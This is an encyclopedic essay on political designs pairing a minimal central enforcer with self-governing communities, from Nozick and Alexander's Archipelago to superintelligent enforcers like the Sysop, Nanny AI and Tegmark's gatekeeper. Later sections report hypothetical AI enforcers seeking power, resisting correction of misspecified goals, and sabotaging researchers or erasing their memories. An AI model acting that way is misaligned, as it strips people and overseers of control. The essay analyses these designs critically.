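# Minimal central enforcement over self-governing communities: designs for a world with advanced AI

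## What these designs are and the problem they answer

Minimal central enforcement is a family of political designs that divide government into two layers. The upper layer is a single authority with overwhelming force, which it may use only for a short list of purposes, such as stopping wars, weapons that could kill everybody, and some kinds of coercion. The lower layer consists of many communities that choose their own laws, economies and religions, even ones their neighbours find foolish or repellent. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known version, a "framework for utopia", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and the blogger Scott Alexander later sketched a similar design called Archipelago. More recent writers have applied the idea to a world with advanced AI. The most ambitious proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), would put an AI enforcer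 aboard every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star.

The *central enforcer*, or *centre*, is the authority at the top, and it may be human or AI. *The code* is the small set of rules that it applies everywhere. A *community* is any self-governing group under the centre, from a village to a state or a settled star system. The older term *night-watchman state* means a government that only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Some of the designs give the centre roughly those duties. Others leave ordinary theft and fraud to the communities and use the centre only for catastrophes.

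Suppose one community is a strict religious order, another a free-trade port and another a commune without private property. The centre does not interfere with these ways of life, but it steps in if the port starts making a plague pathogen or the order invades the commune. In many versions it also steps in if the order stops members from leaving, because each person holds an *exit right*, an enforceable right to leave a community without penalty. Some people will still stay because they are too young or too frightened to leave. They can become an *internal minority*, people whom their own community's majority or rulers can oppress, and writers in this tradition disagree sharply about how much the centre owes them.

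### Two dangers

The designs are meant to avoid both authoritarianism and anarchy. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, call these outcomes the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan", building on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the power that ends the war of all against all by holding a monopoly on legitimate violence.) On this account, free societies live in a narrow corridor between the two and are not guaranteed to stay there.

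Despotism is the more familiar fear. An authority that controls everything may be cruel, or it may mean well but be wrong, with nobody outside it able to show the mistake. The extreme case is *lock-in*, in which nobody can change the rules, values or rulers any longer, possibly for ever.

The danger of an absent Leviathan is less obvious, because a world without a centre can look attractive. In a *multipolar world*, several independent powers exist and none can impose its will on the rest. Such a world might be fairly peaceful under *defence dominance*, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them, because every community could then look after itself. Forethought considers this case for settled star systems and still finds three ways in which one rogue system could ruin things for the others. It could join a race for unclaimed resources that burns up much of them.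 It could set off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, if physics permits one. Or it could create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that no neighbour can breach. This last case is a problem for anyone who hopes good defences can replace government, because they would protect a monstrous community just as well as a decent one.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced a concept that recurs in later discussion. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to fend off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. A government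 of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A world order can meet this definition however much or little its agency uses these powers.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back but each party gains by going ahead. Examples include arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. He also worries about competition that slowly selects for ways of life nobody would have chosen. Finally, he considers the case where one state or clique gains a *decisive advantage*, enough force to defeat all rivals combined, and uses it to take what it likes. A singleton that people had set up beforehand might have shared the gains more fairly.

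A singleton could contain many kinds of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than humans in practically every field, could run one so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. It could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. This is an early form of the hybrid design. Bostrom adds that we shouldn't assume every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as a tendency to expand their own powers. This is reasonable, but it only shows that a singleton could avoid this tendency. Because a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, it will stay restrained only as long as it, or whoever controls it, wants to.

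Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to check it, so a whole civilisation would go bad with it. Today, competitors overtake bad states, neighbours sometimes invade them, some of their people emigrate, and better ideas reach them from abroad. As a hedge, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies. Even someone with no particular attachment to liberty could accept this argument for self-governing communities. But while this variety would help guard against communities stagnating, it would do little to protect them if the centre turned on them all.

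Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the growth of social organisation from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, but those are very few cases to base a forecast on.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later made the best-developed case for running those risks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since people cannot un-invent a technology.

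His main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. A secret that simple would leak, or other physicists would rediscover it. Even if governments closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, a few people out of millions would still destroy cities, from hatred or delusion, or just to see what would happen.

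The hypothesis runs as follows. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one, and three features define it:

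- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

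Different black balls require different remedies. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would let individuals cause mass destruction. A technology that made a first strike safe would give states a reason to attack, because whoever attacked first would escape harm. A much worse version of global warming could happen without any malicious actor, if a great many people each did something slightly harmful because it benefited them. Bostrom also allows for accidents, such as an experiment that destroys the planet even though everyone involved had judged it worth running. An enforcer could not prevent such an accident unless somebody had recognized the danger beforehand.

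Bostrom considers four responses: halting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He finds the first two inadequate. Halting technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, although it makes sense to avoid particular lines of research and to develop protective technologies early. Changing people's motives achieves too little. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easily usable weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how destructive such weapons would be, and a single person using the worst of them could cause a catastrophe.

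Bostrom illustrates the policing with an uncomfortable example, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to an officer who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone. Bostrom reckons the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, but he does not estimate what such a system would really cost. The Panopticon is not much use against a safe first strike and may even make matters worse, since the dangerous party is the state that runs the cameras. Preventing such a strike requires an authority above states that can forbid the weapon and inspect for it.

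Some dangers need both remedies. One example is a biological agent that could kill billions after one release. A state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put everybody else at risk, even if it were admirable in other respects. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. A code that only required communities to leave each other alone would not be enough against this kind of threat, because the centre would also have to intervene within them.

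The argument supports a central power that can suppress acts a very large supermajority condemns and resolve international problems where failure would mean devastation. It gives no reason to make states cooperate on anything else. A government that is minimal in what it forbids can therefore still need almost total surveillance to enforce its few prohibitions.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A history of drawing only white and grey balls cannot settle the question, because a civilisation could have that history through luck or because the urn holds no black balls. He deliberately leaves the case against surveillance and world government mostly to others, but acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments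 that would reveal a better way. He replies to people who would rather wait for a clear threat that a surveillance system takes many years to build, whereas a recipe for mass destruction might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system and keep it on standby, though he admits that even this may make oppression more likely.

### Why advanced AI makes the question practical

Until recently, the argument seemed hypothetical because no government could watch everyone and no one person could create a plague. Advanced AI could make both easier.

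AI could make enforcement cheap. The Panopticon relies on software to watch people, and the rest of the enforcement apparatus would rely on software too. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He is worried about dictators, but the point also applies to a minimal centre. AI officers might never take a bribe, but they might also never refuse an unjust order unless somebody had built them to.

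Enforcement could also become close to permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) claims that artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper does not predict whether this will happen. It also assumes *aligned AI*, systems that reliably do what their designers or principals intend, and acknowledges that nobody has yet solved the problem of building them.

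A centre this strong might emerge without anyone planning it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leading superpower in an AI race to become able, at some point, to neutralise its adversaries easily and then maintain an unassailable world order. On that view, a central enforcer is coming anyway, and the remaining questions are who will control it and under what limits.

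AI could meanwhile help people who want to cause mass destruction. Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both, since somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI system that patiently guides anybody through the work would give that ability to people with the motive. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed its models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, though this is a developer's hedged account of its own products. He accepts the good objection that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project of several months or may find disease an unappealing weapon, but he considers this flimsy protection because the motive has to arise only once.

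It is unclear whether defenders can keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may widen it. The report treats how to influence that balance as an open question. Amodei is pessimistic about biology because germs spread by themselves, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly across whole populations. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defence might keep pace with enough investment. If he is right, the case for central enforcement is much stronger for some technologies than for others.

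AI systems may also need governing. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that many AI agents pursuing their own goals could create something like Hobbes's state of nature. The paper proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which AIs with different objectives cooperate to restrain selfish ones. It lists collusion and concentration of power among the proposal's risks.

### From full control to no centre

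An AI Leviathan of that kind could enforce rules without relying on any one enforcer. Bostrom imagined something similar in 2005, a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers, so that joining is eventually in everyone's interest. He still counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) relies on more ordinary institutions and argues that people concerned with the far future have underestimated familiar liberal tools.

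The options range from world dictatorship, which gives the centre the most authority, to what Forethought calls "galactic anarchy", which gives it the least, with the hybrid designs in between. Ranking them by how much the centre needs to see gives a different order.

| Arrangement | What the centre may do | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Total control, such as a world dictatorship | Anything, including choosing everyone's ends | As much as it likes |
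| Sovereign AI, an alternative that Forethought mentions | Make all the important decisions in each star system | Nearly everything |
| Hybrid: night-watchman state over communities (Nozick; Archipelago is a relative) | Stop force, theft and fraud; enforce contracts | Mostly complaints and evidence after the fact |
| Hybrid: AI nightwatchman (Forethought) | Protect property rights; prevent galactic catastrophe and astronomical suffering; possibly enforce contracts and collect taxes | Plausibly every large industrial facility, and how people use computing power |
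| Hybrid: catastrophe-only centre (Bostrom's two remedies) | Prevent the devastation of civilisation | Potentially every person, all the time |
| Shared enforcement (self-enforcing code; AI Leviathan) | No single centre; members enforce common rules on one another | Enough for members to tell who keeps the rules |
| No centre (multipolar world; "galactic anarchy") | Nothing | Nothing |

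## A minimal state over many communities: Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander

In the first two parts of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a night-watchman state is legitimate and that no larger state is. He then admits that such a state looks dull beside the societies that utopian writers promise, and that it is hard to imagine anyone fighting for it. In Part III, he replies that a night-watchman state is just what people would need to pursue many utopias at once. This argument does not rely on the first two parts' moral claims about rights, so readers who reject those claims can still take it seriously.

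### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick asks you to imagine a world to live in, with whomever you like in it. Every rational inhabitant can then stay or imagine a world of their own and move there, and the inhabitants of that new world have the same choice. He wants to know whether the moving ever stops, and what a world would be like if everyone in it chose to stay.

In Nozick's terms, an *association* is a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" is one that some of them may not leave. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another association that they would rather live in and believe would last.

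An association is unstable if it contains some smaller group whose members would each be better off living only with one another, because that group would secede. You could not be the absolute monarch of a stable association, for example, because your subjects would be better off in a copy of it without you, so they would all move there. A clique of exploiters could not last in a stable association either, because the people they exploited would leave in the same way.

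This condition is close to what game theorists call the *core*. An allocation of goods is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by withdrawing with its own goods. Economists had already proved that, under certain conditions, every equilibrium of a competitive market lies in the core. Nozick expected similar results for his worlds, but he warned that his model was in some ways more complicated and that he could not simply borrow the economists' theorems.

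### What each member receives

From this, Nozick argues that each member of a stable association receives their *marginal contribution*, the difference their presence makes to everyone else. An association will admit you only if its members gain at least as much from having you as they give up to get you, so you can't receive more than you contribute.

Competition stops associations from offering you much less than you are worth to them. Suppose a doctor would be worth 100 units to any of several associations, and one offers her 60. Another would still gain by offering 80, and another by offering 95, so the bids climb towards 100. Real employers might agree to keep offers low, but in the model the doctor can always imagine one more bidder outside the agreement.

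She may still gain more from her membership than the others give up, since some benefits, such as good company, require no sacrifice from them. For this reason Nozick doubts that people would surround themselves with less gifted admirers. He thinks they would rather live among people who are as talented as they are, but in different ways.

Members can also agree to share on another basis. If everyone in an association accepts equal shares, each member gets one, and a dissenter moves to an association whose members agree with him. Nozick concedes that a principle every member of an association accepts might be atrocious.

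You could cheat in Nozick's model by imagining slaves who most want to be your slaves and so would never leave. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that you may not describe your world so that its inhabitants must, as a matter of logic, most want to live in it or to obey a particular person. You also may not give them a history that you know would cause them to want this. He says he would add a further proviso for each new trick. Nobody can add such provisos outside the model, where real communities do bring up children to want the life their parents chose.

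Nozick never proves that any stable association exists, and he gives an example in which no association of finite size is stable. Suppose a community of *n* members produces *n*² units of wellbeing and divides them equally. Each member gets *n*, so people keep leaving small communities for larger ones. Nozick doesn't mention that the members in this example also can't all receive their marginal contributions. Ten people produce 100 units and nine produce 81, so each of the ten contributes 19. Giving each of them 19 would take 190 units, but there are only 100. It therefore can't be a general law of free association that members receive their marginal contributions. The law fails where people produce much more together than apart, which is a large part of why they form communities.

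### From the model to a real framework

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart of this model the *framework*, a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He lists several ways reality differs from the model.

Nobody can create the companions they want, so there may be too few people to sustain someone's ideal community. The number of communities will be limited, and most people will have to settle for the nearest match. Real communities also invade and pollute their neighbours and quarrel over borders, whereas in the model one world can affect another only by attracting its members. Finding out about other communities takes effort, moving takes money, and some communities will deliberately keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

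These differences weaken the bidding argument a good deal. Suppose a woman would lose some amount *C* by leaving, counting her house, her job and her friends as well as the fare. She will then stay even if her community leaves her worse off than the best alternative would, by anything up to *C*. *C* is zero in the model but large for many real people, and largest for those with deep roots or dependants. The supply of new bidders is also limited, because the land already has owners and communities can turn applicants away.

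Nozick grants that when we can't meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting most of them might be worse than meeting fewer. So he doesn't rest his case for the framework on the model alone.

Nozick also argues that people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Buddha, Emma Goldman and a few dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He adds that even if there were one best society, nobody could work out in advance what it was. A planner who draws up a perfect society is using what Nozick calls a *design device*. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In the framework, the filtering happens when people leave communities they dislike or change them. People then imitate the communities that survive, so later candidates should be better than earlier ones. Because people keep records, they can also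 retry a failed idea when conditions are different.

But such a filter selects communities that keep their members, and these will tend to be good only if members are able to leave and know where else they could go.

The framework is also politically attractive. Missionaries who think everyone should live as they do can accept it if they want to persuade people rather than force them, because they expect to succeed eventually. Nozick thinks only utopians who favour compulsion would have to reject it.

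### What Nozick's centre does

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. They may ban books, regulate sex and make everyone share their income equally, without letting members opt out of the rules they dislike. Nozick had argued earlier that a nation may not do this to its citizens. He thinks a small community such as a kibbutz may, because its members meet face to face and can't avoid what offends them, and because they might own their land jointly, which would entitle them to set the rules on it. He says he can't resolve whether the majority in an ordinary village could ban offensive behaviour from the public streets. His reasons suit a commune of two hundred people but would not justify the same powers for a state of fifty million, let alone a settled star system, so any design with large communities needs a different justification for these powers.

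He also worries about communities that change. An outsider who dislikes the rules can fairly be told not to join, but it is much harsher to tell someone who has spent half a lifetime there to leave. He suggests that people write compensation into their agreement when they enter, so that they can pay for a move. That would work for adults who join, but not for people born in the community, who never negotiated an agreement.

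In Nozick's design, the centre's main job is to keep the framework working. It stops communities from seizing one another's people or property, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. He does not say what form the centre should take. On how to control it, he refers readers to the existing literature on federations and on checks and balances, and says he has nothing special to add.

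Several unsolved cases concern people who want to leave their community. They may have received an expensive education on the understanding that they would use it at home, or they may be abandoning a family or fleeing a punishment. Children are a harder case still, because Nozick insists that somebody must make sure they learn about other ways of life, even when their parents object. He says that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, but it is hard to see how a duty to inform other people's children follows from protection against force, theft and fraud.

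Nozick would make only the framework's voluntary character permanent. But he also thinks a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. If everyone contracted out of the framework in that way, it would stop operating until their children came of age.

### Kukathas and authority without a hierarchy

Nozick's centre enforces individual rights, so it needs a view of what those rights are. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks for less agreement. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. He replaces the usual picture of superior and subordinate authorities with an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions.

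Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that each association makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and that people who won't comply either leave or face exclusion. An association gets its authority from its members' willingness to stay. It needs neither a state licence nor certification that its practices are liberal. It also has no claim to special cultural rights, since its members are exercising a freedom that everyone has.

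Kukathas cares more about conscience than choice. Many liberals value a culture because it gives people options and lets them question the beliefs they grew up with. Norton describes Kukathas's example of a fisherman who may have no interest in questioning his view of the world, and may have an interest in shielding it from challenge. Even if he cares nothing for freedom, freedom of association is useful to him because it lets him live among people who share his beliefs, whether or not he chose those beliefs.

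It follows that the centre should not try to make communities internally just. People disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion, and a centre that imposed its own answer would force some of them to live against their consciences. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), Kukathas has evident sympathy with some kinds of anarchism but does not call every role for the state illegitimate. The natural remaining role is to keep the peace among associations.

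Kukathas (2018), in *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, writes that forcing everybody to value liberty offends against freedom, while leaving some groups to live without it diminishes liberty in another way. He still favors tolerating even groups that threaten to undermine liberty. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience strongly but think that a freedom to leave does not protect it adequately.

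Overlapping jurisdictions also create a structural problem for Kukathas. Suppose a girl's parents belong to different associations, and each association claims the right to educate her. If neither association ranks above the other, somebody else has to decide, or the stronger one wins. Whoever decides is a superior authority for that purpose, so Kukathas needs at least a little of the hierarchy he wants to avoid.

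### Alexander's Archipelago, rule by rule

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) reaches a similar design from an everyday example. Alexander was on a diet, and his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. He was free not to eat them, but resisting would have been much easier if they weren't there. Other people's behaviour affects us even when it does us no direct injury. Yet if governments may suppress every indirect harm, each faction will try to ban whatever it dislikes in the others. Alexander therefore proposes letting people choose their surroundings by choosing their community.

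In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Most colonies have a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, which can range from direct democracy to absolute monarchy. A central enforcer called UniGov has authority over the colonies.

**War.** No community may attack another. Each contributes to a common military, which puts down any invader. A night-watchman state would do the same.

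**Externalities.** UniGov also acts when one community's activities damage the others, as carbon emissions do. This covers harms that have no clear aggressor. If rising seas flood an island, a court looking for an act of force might find none, because no single factory caused the flood. But every community emits some carbon, so UniGov would have to decide how much is too much and measure emissions everywhere. That takes more knowledge and discretion than stopping an invasion.

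**Unwanted media.** Each community decides how much outside information to receive, and nobody may send it broadcasts or goods it has rejected. A pure night-watchman state would allow a television signal because it neither robs nor injures anyone, but the signal could still destroy the way of life of a community that had given up television. The rule's weakness is that it lets each community choose what to keep out, and its rulers may want to block news that would tempt members to leave.

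**Free transport out.** Anyone who wants to leave a community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket. UniGov's capital accepts everybody, which fixes a serious problem with a bare right to leave: it is worth little to someone whom no other community will admit. If a community uses coercion to keep someone, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander is presumably joking about the scale of the punishment, since taken literally it would also fall on innocent neighbours and anyone else hoping to escape.

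**Lessons for children.** Every child, whatever their other schooling, attends a class where a UniGov representative teaches them about the other communities and where to go if they want to leave. UniGov also enforces fairly strict laws on raising children. Nozick could only stipulate that nobody had made the inhabitants of a world want to live in it, and Alexander's classes are meant to achieve something like this in practice. They are also UniGov's deepest intrusion into the communities, and they override the previous rule about outside information. Alexander wants the class to give a "non-brainwashed" view of the world. A devout community might well see the syllabus as a rival creed, and Alexander does not explain who would write it or how parents could challenge it.

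**Taxes on movers.** Parents might move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, then leave when their children have grown up and let others pay for the next generation. Alexander imagines that UniGov would charge such people extra tax in their new home. This is one answer to Nozick's question about what people owe a community when they leave it. Alexander notes that the tax might force a woman to subsidise the community that had oppressed her, so he suggests that the money could go to UniGov instead, though she would still have to pay it. The tax also raises the cost of leaving, which the free ticket had lowered, and UniGov would need some way to distinguish people who leave to avoid paying their share from people who leave to escape oppression.

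Alexander calls UniGov the perfect night-watchman state, apart from the parts about children and taxes, but the exceptions are bigger than he suggests. By the end of his description, UniGov regulates emissions, polices broadcasts, runs embassies, teaches in every school and collects taxes according to where people used to live. When he discusses communities that separate by race, he adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones. This is still much less than a modern state does. Each addition has a reason, and most bring the real world a little closer to Nozick's model, in which nothing hinders people from leaving and everybody knows the alternatives.

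Like Nozick, Alexander says little about how people would restrain the centre. The wizard does not want to rule, and the inhabitants are patriotic about UniGov because it protects their differences. Alexander's stated doubts are practical. The real world has no empty archipelago, and he observes that Americans rarely move for political reasons, even between states. He settles on a more modest proposal, in which people sort themselves into subcultures and online communities without changing countries.

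### Patchwork, with no centre at all

Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug in *Patchwork* (2008), instead leaves out the central state. His world consists of many small realms, each belonging to a sovereign joint-stock corporation. The shareholders own the government and want it to make a profit, and the residents are its customers. Econlib (2009) summarises Yarvin's idea with a passage by the economist Edward Stringham, which describes a single private, for-profit law enforcer in each region. Yarvin calls the arrangement a modified version of monarchy, in a passage quoted in Xenogothic's *centrism and the business ontology of patchwork* (2018). Unlike a king's subjects, who must accept whatever heir is born, the shareholders can replace a bad manager.

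Residents of a Patchwork realm have no vote. Their protection is that a badly run realm will lose customers to a better one. Nozick makes the same bidding argument, but he assumes that everyone can leave and gives a central authority the task of ensuring it. In Patchwork nobody has that task. An owner who expects residents to pay more if they can't leave has a commercial reason to close the border. Moldbug's sympathisers reply that a secure owner would have little reason to control what residents think or whom they associate with, and good reasons to keep them content. That may be true, but residents would have to rely on the owner's judgement of his own interests.

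The analogy with companies also fails at the top. Managers of an ordinary company obey its shareholders partly because a court can make them, but there is no court above a sovereign corporation. Moldbug would instead use cryptography to lock the realm's weapons so that they work only with the owners' authorisation. Combined with the robot armies he envisages, this would prevent a mutiny by the managers or the guards. It would also remove the limit that Amodei sees on today's autocracies, which need people to carry out their orders. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that Yarvin's writing after 2015 reassures people about real autocracy even though nobody has put such safeguards in place.

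Moldbug's design is weakest against the dangers that led Bostrom to want a central enforcer. If one realm starts work on a plague, its neighbours can threaten it, stop trading with it or, if that fails, fight it. They might agree on a treaty with inspectors and a joint force to back it up, but then they would be starting to build a central enforcer themselves.

| Design | Who enforces | What is forbidden everywhere | What protects the individual |
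|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | A minimal central authority, whose form he leaves open | Force, theft and fraud; invading other communities; stopping people from leaving | Individual rights, the right to leave, and any compensation agreed on entry |
| Kukathas's liberal archipelago | Each association over its own members, with a limited role for a state | Compelling people to remain in an association; no common standard of justice inside it | Freedom to leave and to associate with others |
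| Alexander's Archipelago | UniGov, with a common military | War; damage to other communities; unwanted broadcasts and imports; coercion to stay; abusive child-rearing | Free transport, a capital open to all, and lessons about the alternatives |
| Yarvin's Patchwork | The owners of each realm, with nobody above them | Nothing, unless realms agree on it among themselves | The owners' wish to keep paying residents |

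## A superintelligent AI as the single enforcer

Nozick did not specify what form the central enforcer should take, and Alexander said little about what would restrain his. Since 2001, several writers on AI have proposed making an AI the enforcer. It could monitor far more than any police force, and its builders could in principle choose its goals. They might have to choose correctly the first time, because nobody could overrule it afterwards.

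### From the Sysop to the gatekeeper

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and later for all of human space. He starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in peaceful communities called polises. Yudkowsky asks why the polises would stay peaceful.

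Suppose every new superintelligence founds a polis according to its own idea of the good. Most will be decent, but if enough are created, one will eventually be aggressive. If attacking is easier than defending, it will take over everyone who isn't already protected by another superintelligence. If defending is easier, the polises are safe from one another, but a ruling class could create and torture trillions of people inside its own polis, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis". Forethought raised the same problem 25 years later about settled star systems.

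The Sysop would prevent both outcomes because it would run underneath every community. People could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried, for instance, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, just as a computer blocks an illegal operation. Yudkowsky expects the Sysop to keep a presence even on an Earth reserved for people who want to remain biological, so that nobody there can create an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. This rule would protect even a single victim, but enforcing it would require the Sysop to monitor every home computer.

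Yudkowsky also sketches a system of property in which each of the six billion people alive at the time would get an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new person, including a copy of themselves, would have to give that person enough matter and computing power to live on. Without such a rule, the fastest self-copiers could keep claiming new shares until everyone was poor.

Yudkowsky says programmers should build a benevolent AI and let it work out whether a Sysop is a good idea, rather than install one themselves. If the AI found that no single entity can be trusted with power, it would leave humanity with many independent civilisations. He thinks our fear of concentrated power comes from experience with humans, whom evolution shaped to abuse it, and need not apply to minds in general. But under this plan, the AI would judge whether it should rule when it already had the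 power to do so.

Some people in Yudkowsky's circle were uneasy about the Sysop. Samantha Atkins called it "a little too pat and fraught with danger" in a mailing-list exchange. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: making microsingularities* that a slower transition to superintelligence would not help much, except by giving programmers more time to work with an AI near the human level.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan would take breakthroughs nobody knew how to make. He proposed a less ambitious machine, perhaps as much more intelligent than humans as humans are than apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to build something better. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing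 its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

The time limit is an improvement on the Sysop, though the Nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI, not to human governments. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds superintelligence back permanently. Neither version is a minimal centre, because the Nanny must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block any technology that would threaten its ability to do its other work. The majority test would do little to protect a small community whose way of life most people dislike.

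Some critics asked why the Nanny would not make itself a dictator. Goertzel replies that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology. Others cited Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel thinks this applies to AIs that compete with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. This reply is weak, because more resources help with almost any goal even without rivals, and the Nanny has explicit orders to prevent rivals from appearing. He is more candid about the danger that the programmers will specify the Nanny's goals badly and that it will then resist correction. He would tell it to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but he grants that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

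LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page records another objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They suggest that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems involved in programming a fully benevolent superintelligence. If so, Goertzel's Nanny would not be much easier to build.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a superintelligent "gatekeeper" with an even smaller job. It interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. It would begin by spreading ideas about the value of human self-determination. If researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by discreetly erasing their memories of it. Its purpose is about the narrowest anyone has proposed for a centre, yet it may tamper with people's minds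 to achieve it. It would not stop humans from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct, and it might trap them in the Solar System if they needed a superintelligence to leave.

Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" is much closer to Alexander's Archipelago. A superintelligence divides the Earth into sectors for groups such as scholars, artists, hedonists and various religions. Universal rules include bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds local rules, and someone who breaks one can usually choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment. Every child learns that other sectors exist and that they are free to move to them.

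The resemblance to self-government is partly superficial, because the AI, rather than the residents, designed the sectors. The AI also carries out every punishment, even for local offences, because a human who punished another would break the universal rule against harm. In Tegmark's example, two women fall in love in a sector that imprisons people for homosexuality, and the AI lets them choose between jail and never returning to their friends. Alexander's UniGov would merely have tolerated such a law, whereas Tegmark's AI enforces it. Tegmark adds that some residents would want more say over their society but would keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal.

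### Why punishment across light-years comes too late

All of these designs except the Sysop are mainly about one planet, where the enforcer can act within minutes. It couldn't act that quickly between stars. Forethought considers a case where an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy. Civilisations in nearby galaxies might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Each would also rather improve its own defences than fight a distant war, so the aggressor might never be punished.

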